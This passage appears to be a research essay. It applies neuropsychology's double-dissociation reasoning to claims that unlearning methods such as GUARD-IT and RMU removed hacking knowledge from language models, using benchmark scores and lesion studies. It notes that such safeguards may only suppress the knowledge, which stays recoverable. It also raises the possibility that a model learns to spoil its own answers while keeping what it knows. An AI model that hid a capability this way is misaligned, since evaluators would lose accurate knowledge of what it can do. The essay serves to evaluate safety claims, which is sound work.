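# Double dissociation as a standard for claims that one capability was removed from an AI model

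## What is claimed when a capability is said to have been removed?

A double dissociation is a pattern of evidence from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects mental abilities. One patient's injury impairs task A and leaves task B intact, while another patient's injury impairs B and leaves A intact. Neuropsychologists use such pairs to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers who work on artificial neural networks now make similar claims. They alter a language model and report that it lost one ability, such as knowledge of how to break into computers, but kept its other abilities. This is appealing because a model that cannot help an attacker could stay useful to everybody else. It is not obvious how much of the claim the evidence supports, and neuropsychologists have argued over the same problem for decades.

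### Two scores

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical result. The researchers applied their method, GUARD-IT, to Zephyr-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. The model's accuracy fell from 43.10 to 26.47 percent on WMDP-Cyber, a test of hacking knowledge, and from 58.90 to 58.05 percent on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

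WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any, so they collected questions about the precursors and components of hazardous work and removed the sensitive ones. The cyber questions cover the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, delivering that code, and keeping control of the machine afterwards. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) counts 1,987 cyber questions. MMLU is older and covers a much wider range of subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8 percent.

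Every question on both tests has four options, lettered A to D. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters it gives the highest probability. Guessing would get about 25 percent of the questions right, so it helps to read a score as a margin over 25. On WMDP-Cyber the margin shrank from 18.10 points to 1.47, a loss of 92 percent. On MMLU it shrank from 33.90 to 33.05, a loss of 2.5 percent. Guessing on the 1,987 WMDP-Cyber questions would usually give a score within two points of 25, so the model's 26.47 is about what guessing would produce.

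Some papers draw three conclusions together: that the targeted knowledge is gone, that everything else is still there, and that the model kept the two in different places. *SCALPEL* (Fu, Duan and Cai, 2026) promises "precise capability removal without affecting others" and says that its method identifies the small set of directions in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) responsible for the capability. The method trains the model until it gives right and wrong answers equal probability. Because the training aims directly at a chance-level score, reaching that score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

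GUARD-IT is a good case for distinguishing these conclusions because its method is easy to follow. Turani and colleagues start with a forget set, texts representing what the model should lose, and a retain set, texts representing what it should keep. They sort the forget set into topics and record Zephyr-7B's average activations for each topic at one layer. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. When a question comes in, a separate small model compares it with the stored topics. If nothing matches, Zephyr-7B runs exactly as before. If a topic matches, GUARD-IT rotates the activations away from that topic's direction, which makes the answer worse without changing the model's parameters.

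### Three claims

The weakest claim is selective loss, meaning that the intervention impaired the target capability (the one it was meant to remove) far more than it impaired others. Developers sometimes claim only this. Anthropic wrote that during the training of Claude Opus 4.7 it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The phrase refers to a relative reduction and implies nothing about where in the model those capabilities are located.

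If a loss is selective, accuracy on other subjects, including those closest to the target, should stay about the same when researchers test each subject separately. An overall MMLU score can hide a large loss in one subject. The test portion has 14,079 questions, and some subjects have as few as about 100. If every question counts equally, a subject of that size could drop from a perfect score to zero and lower the total by only 0.7 points, less than the 0.85-point drop from GUARD-IT. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with an early version of their method. Overall MMLU accuracy fell from 58.5 to 57.0 percent, while accuracy on the virology and computer security questions fell steeply.

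A selective loss should also look different from general damage to the model, and here GUARD-IT's results are evidence of a selective loss. Turani and colleagues reprint results for three older methods on the same model, Zephyr-7B, and each lowered the MMLU score by more points than the WMDP-Cyber score. SSD, for example, lowered WMDP-Cyber to 35.00 and MMLU to 40.70. General damage to Zephyr-7B therefore seems to reduce general knowledge at least as much as hacking knowledge. A large drop on WMDP-Cyber with little change on MMLU is probably not general damage, though three methods make a small sample.

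Removal is a stronger claim, because it concerns what is left inside the model. A capability that is only blocked is still intact, but something prevents its use. The distinction is easy to miss. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a model, Claude Fable 5, whose guardrails send cybersecurity questions to a different model. Despite the headline, Claude Fable 5 still had the capabilities, and Anthropic released the same model under the name Mythos with some of the safeguards off.

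The usual standard for what a model would be like without a capability is a reference model, which is a comparable model trained without the data that taught that capability. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that meet this standard. In their formal version, D is the training data, F is the forget set and R is the rest of D. Training is partly random (in the order of the data, for example), so training on R gives a probability distribution over models. Unlearning is exact if the altered models have that same distribution, and approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a stated tolerance. The difference can be measured in parameters or in behaviour, as long as the comparison is with retraining on R.

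A reference model can usually answer some questions about the missing subject by guessing from related knowledge. MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning, includes a reference model retrained without a set of news articles. That model still scored 33.1 on questions about the articles' content, against 63.9 for the original. GUARD-IT came close to the reference on verbatim recall, 19.9 against 20.8, but it lowered the score on content questions to 0.7. This is so far below the reference model's score that it looks much more like interference with the answer than ignorance of the articles. WMDP offers no such comparison because it does not define which training data to leave out, so Yoon and colleagues read it as a measure of suppression.

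A claim of removal also implies that the capability cannot easily be recovered by rewording prompts, training the model a little further or undoing the intervention. Researchers use recovery tests to check this. A recovery test is unnecessary for GUARD-IT because Turani and colleagues write that the forgotten content "stays in the parameters" and that deleting their store of topic directions restores the original model. They intend the method for companies that keep their model's parameters private, a setting where this may be acceptable.

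The remaining claim is that the target capability and a comparison ability (one that researchers test to see whether it survived) depend on different neurons, parameters or directions in the activations. If they do, researchers should be able to damage either one and leave the other working. GUARD-IT's scores provide almost no evidence about this. Most MMLU questions have nothing to do with hacking, so they should not set off the gate, and a question that does not set it off gets the original model's answer. The method could produce the same two scores in a network where hacking knowledge and everything else shared every parameter. The scores do show that a program can tell hacking questions from other questions.

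There is some reason to doubt that cyber skill in particular is a separate part of a model. Anthropic reports in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although Anthropic did not specifically train it for them. Anthropic thinks the skill likely reflects general gains in capability. If so, much of what an intervention would have to remove also makes the model good at ordinary programming. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a skill can grow along with general ability and still have some mechanisms of its own.

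The claim needed depends on the purpose. A selective loss may be enough for a company that serves a model over the internet. A company that publishes the parameters also needs removal, because anybody can then modify the model. Separable machinery mostly interests people who want to know how networks work, but it would also give some reason to expect that untested abilities have survived.

### How researchers make a model lose something

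Ablation disables chosen parts of a network while it runs, such as neurons, attention heads (components that carry information between words) or directions in the activations. In the simplest form, the researcher sets the output of some neurons to zero and repeats the test. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) did this with units that appeared to matter for syntax and compared the effect with zeroing random units. Zeroing the selected attention and feed-forward neurons together lowered accuracy on a grammar test by about 3 percent. Zeroing selected hidden states, the activations that pass from layer to layer, also lowered accuracy, but zeroing random hidden states lowered it by almost exactly as much. Without the random comparison, that second drop would have seemed specific to syntax. GUARD-IT also changes activations while the model runs, but it rotates them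 instead of switching them off.

Unlearning usually means changing the trained model itself, often through further training. The crudest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to make the training text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. Nothing in the procedure protects other abilities. On MUSE's collection of books, gradient ascent reduced both measures of what the model remembered to 0.0, but it also reduced the score for general usefulness to 0.0, compared with 74.5 for the retrained reference.

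Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, is more careful. Li and colleagues' benchmark is its usual testing ground, and the method works on activations during training. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the quantity that RMU minimises, which in slightly simpler notation is:

L = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + β·‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the activations at a chosen layer when the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the same activations in a frozen copy of the original model. The first term pulls the activations for a text x_f from the forget set towards c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets how far along it the target lies. The second term, with weight β, penalises any drift from the original activations for a text x_r from the retain set. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example in which a model is meant to forget that a fictional author's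 father was a florist and his mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for both parents to the same point, later layers receive the same input for each, so the model has to give both the same occupation or none.

After RMU, which changes a model's parameters, Zephyr-7B scored 28.20 on WMDP-Cyber and 57.50 on MMLU. With GUARD-IT, which leaves the parameters unchanged, it scored within two points of those results on both tests. A reader therefore could not tell from the scores alone which method had changed the parameters.

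A developer can also plan for removal from the start by letting text on the target subject update only a reserved block of parameters during training, then deleting that block later. This approach tries to make the capability separable, whereas ablation and unlearning have to work with whatever arrangement training produced.

### The missing row

A neuropsychologist would call the GUARD-IT result a single dissociation, because one intervention impaired one task and spared another. A double dissociation also needs a second intervention that impairs the second task and spares the first.

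| | Hacking knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) | Comparison ability (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention on hacking knowledge (GUARD-IT) | Impaired: 43.10 → 26.47 | Spared: 58.90 → 58.05 |
| Intervention on the comparison ability | No result; should be spared | No result; should be impaired |

The empty row matters because hacking knowledge may be more fragile than the comparison ability. Zephyr-7B started only 18 points above chance on WMDP-Cyber and 34 above on MMLU, and a weaker skill might fail first under almost any disturbance. If a second intervention impaired the comparison ability but not hacking knowledge, a difference in fragility could no longer explain both results. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber made this argument about brain injuries in 1955.

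MMLU as a whole would be an awkward choice for that second intervention because one of its 57 subjects is computer security. WMDP's own 1,273 biology questions, which have the same four-option format, would be a better choice. Li and colleagues targeted both biology and cybersecurity, but they alternated between the two while training a single model, so their scores cannot separate the two effects. Two models, one for each subject, would have been enough to fill in the table, with both tests given to each model.

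Some ablation studies do test both ablations on both tasks. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) adopts the neuropsychological criterion directly and computes an index from how much each ablation lowers accuracy on its own task and on the other one. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the 0.1 percent of neurons most selective for each of 46 tasks, in six models. Ablating neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy by 32.0 percent on formal tasks and 3.0 percent on tasks from other domains. Ablating neurons for social reasoning lowered accuracy by only 7.9 percent on social tasks, but that was still more than on tasks from other domains. A pattern that holds in both directions is much harder to attribute to one fragile skill. The same pattern would be weaker evidence from GUARD-IT, whose gate could produce it just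 by sorting the questions.

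## Why does neuropsychology look for two opposite deficits?

Teuber's argument started from a finding about the temporal lobes, the parts of the brain behind the temples. Damage to both impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. Teuber wanted to know whether the temporal lobes' role is specifically visual. The philosopher Davies, in *Double Dissociation* (2010), separates two questions here: whether visual discrimination depends on any other area, and whether the temporal lobes do anything besides vision. An obvious way to approach the second question is to test another sense. If the same subjects can still tell things apart by touch, the damage looks specific to vision.

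Teuber thought this conclusion was premature. Sight and touch might both depend on the temporal lobes, and sight might fail sooner when those lobes are damaged. Teuber called this possibility "hierarchy of function rather than separate localization".

### Lashley's rats

The worry came from Karl Lashley, a psychologist who trained rats, destroyed parts of their cortex (the brain's outer layer) and retested them. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, reported that rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to the visual area, but lost the habit of running a maze after damage to any area of that size. Destroying the visual area also abolished the maze habit in rats that had been blind throughout training, so the loss of sight did not explain the failure.

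Lashley also found that destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex, anywhere, seriously disturbed its performance in a complex maze, while destroying as much as 50 percent left performance in a simpler maze unaffected. If a researcher removed 30 percent, the rat would fail the complex maze and run the simple one, which would look like the loss of one ability and the survival of another. On Lashley's account, however, performance in both mazes depends on the same tissue, and the complex maze requires more of it.

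Later studies cast doubt on details of Lashley's earlier findings. Lashley and Wiley (1933), in *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, built four mazes on one plan, with 4, 8, 12 and 16 blind alleys. If brain damage impairs complex tasks most, the injured rats should have had disproportionate difficulty with the longer mazes, but they did not. Compared with their own errors in the shortest maze, healthy rats made about 3, 4 and 5.5 times as many in the longer mazes, and injured rats made 3.7, 4.2 and 5.6 times as many. Lashley's earlier mazes had differed in layout as well as length, and more of the earlier rats had very large injuries. Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, reanalysed Lashley's data and found that the location of the damage also mattered. Among rats that had lost between 11.6 and 14.9 percent of the cortex, the five with damage in the parieto-occipital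 region, towards the back of the brain, made significantly more errors after surgery, while the four with little or no damage there did not. These groups are tiny, but the results make it hard to maintain that only the amount of damage matters.

Teuber's objection still holds, because it requires only that one task could be more fragile than another. But the failure to replicate is a reason not to infer fragility from difficulty alone. The longest maze was plainly harder than the shortest, yet brain damage did not make it disproportionately harder. Similarly, a low starting score on WMDP-Cyber is a reason to suspect that hacking knowledge is fragile, but only a test could show that it is.

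### Teuber's remedy

Teuber proposed looking for damage somewhere else in the brain with the reverse effect, impairing touch and sparing sight. Davies reconstructs the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. Temporal damage impairs sight, so sight depends on an area that includes the damaged tissue.
2. Damage at the other site spares sight, so the area that sight depends on does not extend that far.
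3. Damage at the other site impairs touch, so the result of the temporal damage was not just a matter of touch being the hardier ability.

If nothing else explains the results, sight depends on some tissue that touch does not need. The same reasoning with the tasks exchanged suggests that touch depends on some tissue that sight does not need. The conclusion covers only sight and touch. Teuber had no evidence about whether temporal damage affects the recognition of patterns in sound, so the argument does not show that the temporal lobes are purely visual.

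### HM and KF

One of a famous pair of patients in memory research was HM, a man with severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes his case. In 1953 surgeons removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, reaching about 8 centimetres back from the tips. When tested in April 1955, at age 29, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, he could not remember having eaten.

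HM's intelligence had not suffered. His IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a standard memory scale, where 100 is average. On the part of the scale that tests learning pairs of words, he scored zero on the hard pairs and low on the easy ones, and practice did not help. His short-term memory was intact. Davies reports that he could repeat six digits forwards and five backwards straight after hearing them.

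KF had the opposite problem. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) reported his case eleven years after he fractured his skull in a motorcycle accident. He could repeat one spoken digit every time, but he repeated only 12 of 20 pairs and 1 of 20 strings of four correctly. His learning was normal. He needed seven attempts to learn a list of ten words, compared with an average of nine for healthy people, and he could still recall seven of the words two months later.

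| | Repeating digits | Learning word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| HM | Normal: span of six | Impaired: zero on hard pairs, low on easy ones |
| KF | Impaired: span of two at best | Normal: 14.5, against an average of 15.72 for his age group |

A short digit span need not mean a poor memory, because the task also requires hearing the digits and saying them. Warrington and Shallice therefore tested those abilities separately. KF listened to lists read at one item per second and tapped whenever he heard a chosen number or letter. He caught 39 of 40 targets and tapped wrongly once, so he was hearing the items well enough. He did no better overall when he pointed to digits on a card instead of speaking, so speech was not the obstacle either. He did much better with digits that he read, repeating 19 of 20 printed pairs compared with 12 of 20 spoken ones. Warrington and Shallice therefore described the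 deficit narrowly, as an impairment of auditory verbal short-term memory.

A language model's test scores need the same scrutiny. A model that could no longer match an answer to its letter would fail WMDP-Cyber regardless of what it knew about hacking. MMLU questions have the same multiple-choice format, so a good MMLU score makes that explanation for a low WMDP-Cyber score unlikely.

### Why KF was a surprise

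The leading theory of memory in the 1960s held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory, so long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs, and more. HM fitted this theory because his operation had removed some of what only long-term memory needs and left short-term memory intact. KF did not fit, because damage to the short-term store should have impaired long-term memory as well. When Elizabeth Warrington first suggested that KF showed this pattern, Tim Shallice replied that it was "theoretically impossible". The finding led psychologists towards theories in which information can enter long-term memory without passing through the store that digit span measures.

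HM's case alone could not have challenged the old theory, because the theory predicted it. KF's case alone would have been a problem for the theory, but someone could still have suggested that the ability to repeat digits is more easily damaged than the ability to learn words. HM's case makes that hard to believe, because his learning failed while his digit span stayed normal.

The old theory could still be defended, because KF's short-term store was badly reduced but not lost, and space for one or two items might be enough to learn pairs of words. His result would then be a resource artifact, in which the tasks need different amounts of the same damaged resource. Other patients showed the same pattern as these two men. *Fractionation of human memory* describes amnesic patients with normal digit spans, and others with normal long-term memory who could repeat only two digits. Fifty years later,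 it was still unclear how selective KF's kind of deficit is, and *Impairments of auditory-verbal short-term memory* (Shallice and Papagno, 2019) re-examined whether the short-term store for speech can fail by itself.

### Three assumptions, applied to networks

Inferring a theory of healthy memory from two patients requires assumptions about minds and injuries. Davies lists three that cognitive neuropsychologists make, and neural networks satisfy some of them much better than others.

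Modularity is the assumption that the mind has components that do somewhat independent jobs, so an injury can impair one and leave others working. These components are defined by function and need not each occupy a single, distinct area of the brain. A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, which may not correspond to one component.

Researchers can switch off a single neuron in a network, which is far more precise than a stroke, but this precision doesn't help much if neurons are the wrong units. A component might be a pattern of activity across thousands of neurons, each of which also takes part in many other patterns. Zeroing a group of those neurons would then damage several components at once, and two abilities might seem inseparable even though removing the right directions from the activations would have separated them. So failing to find a double dissociation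 by ablating neurons is weak evidence that a network has no separable parts.

**Subtractivity** is the assumption that brain damage, in the psychologist Max Coltheart's words, "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". The assumption allows a patient to find a new way to do a task with parts that still work, but not to grow new parts. If KF's brain had grown a new route into long-term memory during the eleven years after his accident, psychologists could infer little about other people from his normal learning.

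Ablation comes close to meeting this assumption because the remaining parameters stay the same and the researcher can test the model before any relearning. But the remaining parts receive inputs unlike any in training, and they may respond in odd ways.

Unlearning, unlike plain ablation, can add new mechanisms to a model because it involves further training. A model might learn to recognise questions about hacking and spoil its own answers while keeping all its knowledge. A double dissociation could then come from a mechanism that the researchers had added, as with GUARD-IT's gate. This is probably the most serious obstacle to applying Teuber's argument to unlearning.

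Inferring separate mental components from a double dissociation assumes universality, meaning that all healthy people have the same basic mental architecture. Without this assumption, the difference between HM's and KF's deficits could reflect two differently organised minds. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* objects that neuropsychologists tend to take universality for granted. When a striking dissociation turns up in only a few patients, they attribute its rarity to the small chance that an injury will damage one component cleanly. It could also be rare because those patients' brains were unusual before the injury.

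Controlled comparisons are much easier with networks than with patients. A researcher can copy Zephyr-7B, ablate one set of neurons in one copy and another set in another, and know that both copies started out identical. The intact model serves as the control. Warrington and Shallice had no test results from before KF's accident and had to compare him with healthy people of his age. Scoville and Milner had HM's earlier IQ but report no earlier memory score. A researcher working with a network can run every test beforehand, repeat the same lesion, make it larger or smaller, and try hundreds of random lesions for comparison.

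All those lesions were made in one network, and abilities may be arranged differently in another model, or in the same design trained again from different random starting values. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* ran its ablations in six models, which supports a general claim better than any number of lesions in one. A developer who wants to know about a single product may only need results from that product's network.

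### When two abilities fail together

Neuropsychologists put much less weight on joint deficits as evidence for a shared part than on separate deficits as evidence for separate parts. Two components can do unrelated jobs but sit next to each other in the brain. Most injuries that reach one will then reach the other, and patients will lose both abilities together.

Unlearning can produce the same illusion. Suppose a developer tries to remove hacking knowledge and the model gets worse at ordinary programming too. The two abilities may rely on the same mechanisms, as one would expect from Anthropic's remarks about Claude Opus 5. But the forget set may have contained a lot of ordinary code, or the edit may have been stronger than necessary. A narrower edit might leave programming intact.

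In a network, researchers can strengthen this kind of evidence by testing many lesions, in different places and of different sizes. If the two abilities decline together across these lesions, neighbouring positions are a poor explanation for the shared decline. Researchers would still have to rule out general damage, which impairs most abilities at once.

### How strong is the inference?

Teuber wrote in 1955 that "conclusive proof" required double dissociation. This claim was too strong. Lawrence Weiskrantz wrote in 1968 that double dissociation was logically insufficient for the conclusion, and he later called the reasoning "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that".

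Davies agrees with Weiskrantz and calls the reasoning inference to the best explanation. A scientist favours the available explanation that best accounts for the evidence, knowing that a better one may turn up. Observations never entail a theory that goes beyond them, in neuropsychology or any other field. Davies thinks that critics have held double dissociations to an odd standard, one they don't apply to other evidence such as reaction times.

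The critics still have a point. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes how researchers systematically damaged a simple electrical system whose parts they already knew. The critics argue that double dissociations in such a system typically fail to reveal its real components. Chater concludes that double dissociation is not generally a reliable guide to mental structure, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence. Davies could accept most of this, because he claims only that a double dissociation can shift the balance of support between competing theories.

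If that is right, the value of a result depends a great deal on the competing theories. A brain-injured man known as GR read the word "guilty" aloud as "hangman". The dominant theory of reading at the time held that readers must turn print into sound before they can understand it, but GR had reached something close to the meaning without getting a single sound right. His case counted heavily against the theory, even without a second patient, because the theory ruled out such an error.

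## Can a double dissociation arise without separate parts?

Teuber wanted a second lesion to rule out the explanation that one task was more fragile. Whether it does depends on which scores a researcher compares. One patient can do better on the first task than on the second, and another patient the reverse, even though both have damage to the same part of the brain and differ only in how much of it they have lost. Tim Shallice, who had studied KF, described this problem in a 1988 book and called the misleading pattern a resource artifact.

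### One resource and two tasks

Suppose two tasks depend on the same part of a brain or network, and damage leaves this part with less of some resource, such as working neurons. A performance/resource curve gives the score on a task for each remaining amount of the resource. Davies's only restriction on these curves is that performance cannot improve as the resource shrinks.

A single dissociation can easily arise because one task is harder than the other. Shallice's example is a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. Rare words are harder to read, so it would be odd to conclude that the brain has separate systems for common and rare words. Nick Chater and Giorgio Ganis similarly point out in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* that many people can walk normally but hardly run, because running demands more from the same body.

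A single resource can also produce a pair of opposite dissociations, though such a case is harder to construct. In this invented example, the score on task II falls in proportion to the damage, while the score on task I stays high until the damage is extensive and then drops sharply.

| | Resource left | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|---|
| No damage | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Patient A (mild damage) | 70 | 95 | 70 |
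| Patient B (severe damage) | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Patient A scores 25 points higher on task I than on task II, and patient B scores 10 points higher on task II than on task I. The patients differ only in the amount of damage, and B is worse than A at both tasks. Comparing only each patient's own two scores would make their deficits look opposite.

Something very like this happens in real networks. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, trained a small network on regular items, whose outputs followed a consistent rule, and irregular items, whose outputs were arbitrary. No part of the network was reserved for either kind. Some items appeared in training 20 times as often as others. Bullinaria then weakened every connection by the same factor, so the damage varied only in severity. With mild damage, the network did better on the frequent irregular items than on the rare regular ones, but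 severe damage reversed this.

### Two ways to compare the scores

Davies distinguishes two definitions of double dissociation, labelled DD1 and DD2.

- **DD1** compares each patient's own two scores. Patient A does significantly better on task I than on task II, and patient B does significantly better on task II than on task I.
- **DD2** compares the patients with each other. A does significantly better than B on task I, and B does significantly better than A on task II. This is a crossover.

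The invented patients meet only the first definition, and no choice of curves could have made them meet the second. To prove this, let r_A and r_B be the amounts of resource that A and B have left, and let f(r) and g(r) be the scores on tasks I and II with resource r.

1. If A beats B on task I, then f(r_A) > f(r_B). Since f never rises as the resource shrinks, A must have more of the resource, so r_A > r_B.
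2. If B beats A on task II, then g(r_B) > g(r_A). By the same reasoning r_B > r_A.
3. Both inequalities cannot be true, so one resource cannot produce a crossover.

The proof works for curves of any shape, but it assumes that both patients have the same two curves. People's curves may differ before any injury, whereas two copies of one language model start with the same curves, so the argument is stronger for networks. The proof also assumes that a single number can describe the damage and that the differences in score are not just noise.

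Neuropsychologists often require each patient to be normal on one task and impaired on the other, a pattern that Shallice calls classical. This sounds stricter than requiring a crossover, but noise can determine whether a patient meets it. If the normal range on task II begins at 90, a patient who scores 89 counts as impaired and one who scores 91 counts as normal, though the two-point gap could easily be chance. Davies therefore considers the crossover crucial for excluding a resource artifact, and the classical requirement less important.

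For language models, this means comparing two interventions on the same test. It also avoids comparing a point on WMDP-Cyber with a point on MMLU, which is hard to interpret because the tests differ in difficulty and in how far above chance the model started.

The published results for Zephyr-7B include a crossover. The version altered by the older method SSD scored about 9 points higher than the GUARD-IT version on hacking questions and about 17 points lower on general ones. With thousands of questions, these gaps are far too large to be chance, so the two methods cannot differ only in how much of the same damage they did. But both methods targeted hacking knowledge, and GUARD-IT works through its gate. The crossover reflects a difference between the methods and is no evidence that Zephyr-7B keeps hacking knowledge in a separate place.

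### What a crossover leaves open

The results for HM and KF also cross over, but a defender can keep the old theory of memory. The crossover rules out a single resource, and that theory always had two parts that could fail: the short-term store, which both tasks use, and a further part that only long-term memory needs.

A double dissociation can arise even when both tasks use every part of a system. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, imagines a system that names shapes in two stages. Rectangles and ovals both pass through both stages, but the first stage handles rectangles more easily and the second handles ovals more easily. A little damage to the first stage stops the system from naming ovals, and a little damage to the second stops it from naming rectangles. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though neither stage is specific to either shape.

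Suppose, using invented numbers, that handling ovals requires 60 percent of the first stage's capacity and 20 percent of the second's, and that handling rectangles requires the reverse. Cutting the first stage to 40 percent of its capacity abolishes the ability to handle ovals but spares rectangles. Cutting it to 10 percent abolishes both abilities. A researcher who suspects an arrangement like this in a network can test for it by enlarging the lesion until the whole part is gone. If the comparison ability still survives, it probably did not need that part, unless something else took over the part's function.

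A double dissociation can also arise when two tasks share nearly everything. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, describes one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The chemistry for the two foods presumably differs in some small step and is otherwise the same, so it would be a mistake to infer that people have one digestive system for prawns and another for peanuts.

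This example is less damaging to Teuber's argument than it seems, because there is still something specific to each food. But it shows that the "separate parts" may be very small. An intervention might remove a small component that a model needs only for hacking questions and leave intact everything else the model uses to answer them. The scores could look the same as if it had removed a large body of knowledge.

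Chater also describes a case that depends on back-up strategies. A person normally stands and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If the right hand is injured, the person can pick fruit with the left hand but cannot write with it. If the legs are injured, the person can write from a chair but cannot reach the fruit. Both tasks normally use the legs and the right hand equally, so the double dissociation comes entirely from which back-up strategies remain after each injury.

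Finally, a double dissociation can arise in a continuous system that has no separate parts. Shallice's example is the visual field, the area a person can see without moving the eyes. One patient might see perfectly 9 degrees from the centre of gaze and be blind at 15 degrees, while another might be blind at 9 degrees and see perfectly at 15. Different brain cells handle the two positions, but they belong to one continuous map, so it makes little sense to call them separate systems.

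Knowledge in a language model could be arranged along a continuum too. Ordinary programming shades into debugging, then finding security flaws, then exploiting them. If the model's machinery changed just as gradually from one ability to the next, two lesions far enough apart would produce a double dissociation between programming and hacking. Still, no boundary would separate the two, and both lesions would impair the abilities in between.

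### Lesions in small networks

All these cases show that a double dissociation without separate parts is logically possible. Simulations help show how often a network without obvious parts actually produces one.

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a network with 8 input units, 8 output units and 16 hidden units in between. It learned to copy eight binary digits, except that when the first four digits were all ones or all zeros it had to flip the last three. The input 11110101, for example, should give 11110010. Of the 256 possible inputs, 224 followed the copying rule and 32 the flipping rule. These are some of the strongest effects they found when they damaged the trained network:

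| Damage | Errors on copying rule | Errors on flipping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Rescale all connections equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

The two single connections give a clear crossover. Nobody had designed a copying part or a flipping part, and Bullinaria and Chater concluded that the few crucial units performed no identifiable function by themselves. Rescaling all the connections never gave a double dissociation in their experiments, but generally damaged the less common rule and spared the more common one.

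They also tried networks with completely random weights, which had learned nothing and should each make errors on about half the digits under either rule. In 10,000 trials, 85 networks showed a difference between the rules so large that, according to a standard chi-squared test, only about one should have shown it. The test was probably wrong because it assumes that errors are independent, while one set of weights affects many outputs at once. When they used a different kind of rule, large differences were rarer than the test predicted. A small p-value is therefore not a reliable sign of a real dissociation in a network, and it is safer to compare the result with a large set of random lesions.

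Shallice had objected to earlier simulations of this sort because they were so small that single units mattered too much. Bullinaria and Chater largely agreed. Their network had twice as many hidden units as the task required, but removing one could still make half its answers wrong.

A later study by the same two researchers, which Bullinaria reviews and extends, found that the apparent double dissociations disappeared in larger networks. Removing hidden units, removing connections, shrinking the weights and adding noise all had similar effects, with regular items surviving longer than irregular ones. This is because regular items support one another during training. In a model that learns to read aloud, practising "dint" improves performance on "tint", while practising "pint" makes it worse. It therefore takes more damage to cause errors on regular items.

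What counts as large enough can be measured. An output unit adds up contributions from the hidden units, and Bullinaria divides each contribution by the total:

C = c_ij / Σ_k c_ik

Here c_ij is what hidden unit j contributes to output unit i. If C is much smaller than one, removing unit j hardly changes the output. With 30 hidden units, many single contributions were larger than the total, which can happen because positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With 100, very few were. Bullinaria estimates that avoiding these artifacts can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units. A language model has far more units than this, but if a handful of them have very large effects on the output, lesions to those units could still produce the same artifacts.

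### Do larger networks settle it?

Gonnerman, Harm and Andersen, in *The Role of Frequency in Modeling Double Dissociations*, thought that the result for larger networks depended on unrealistic training data. Irregular English verbs such as "go" tend to be very common, and the earlier simulations had not reproduced this. Gonnerman and colleagues repeated them with frequencies modelled on the English past tense and up to 600 hidden units. Their large networks did lose the regular items and keep the exceptions, but relatively rarely. They note that such cases are rare among patients too.

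Bullinaria later found a full crossover in a network without separate parts. The network learned 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and the irregular items appeared about 30 times as often. Regularity and frequency both protect an item, but at different rates as damage grows. Removing hidden units and removing connections also cause damage at different rates. By choosing the right amount of each kind of damage, Bullinaria produced one damaged network that was better on regular items and another that was better on irregular ones.

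This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only when a single number can describe the damage. If a researcher uses ablation to remove hacking knowledge and further training to remove biology knowledge, a crossover may come from the difference between the methods. As a precaution, the researcher could use the same method for both, which would rule out that explanation.

*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) reports the best-known simulation, which concerns two patients with reading problems. CAV read 55 percent of abstract words and 36 percent of concrete ones, while PW read 13 percent of abstract words and 67 percent of concrete ones. The obvious explanation is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

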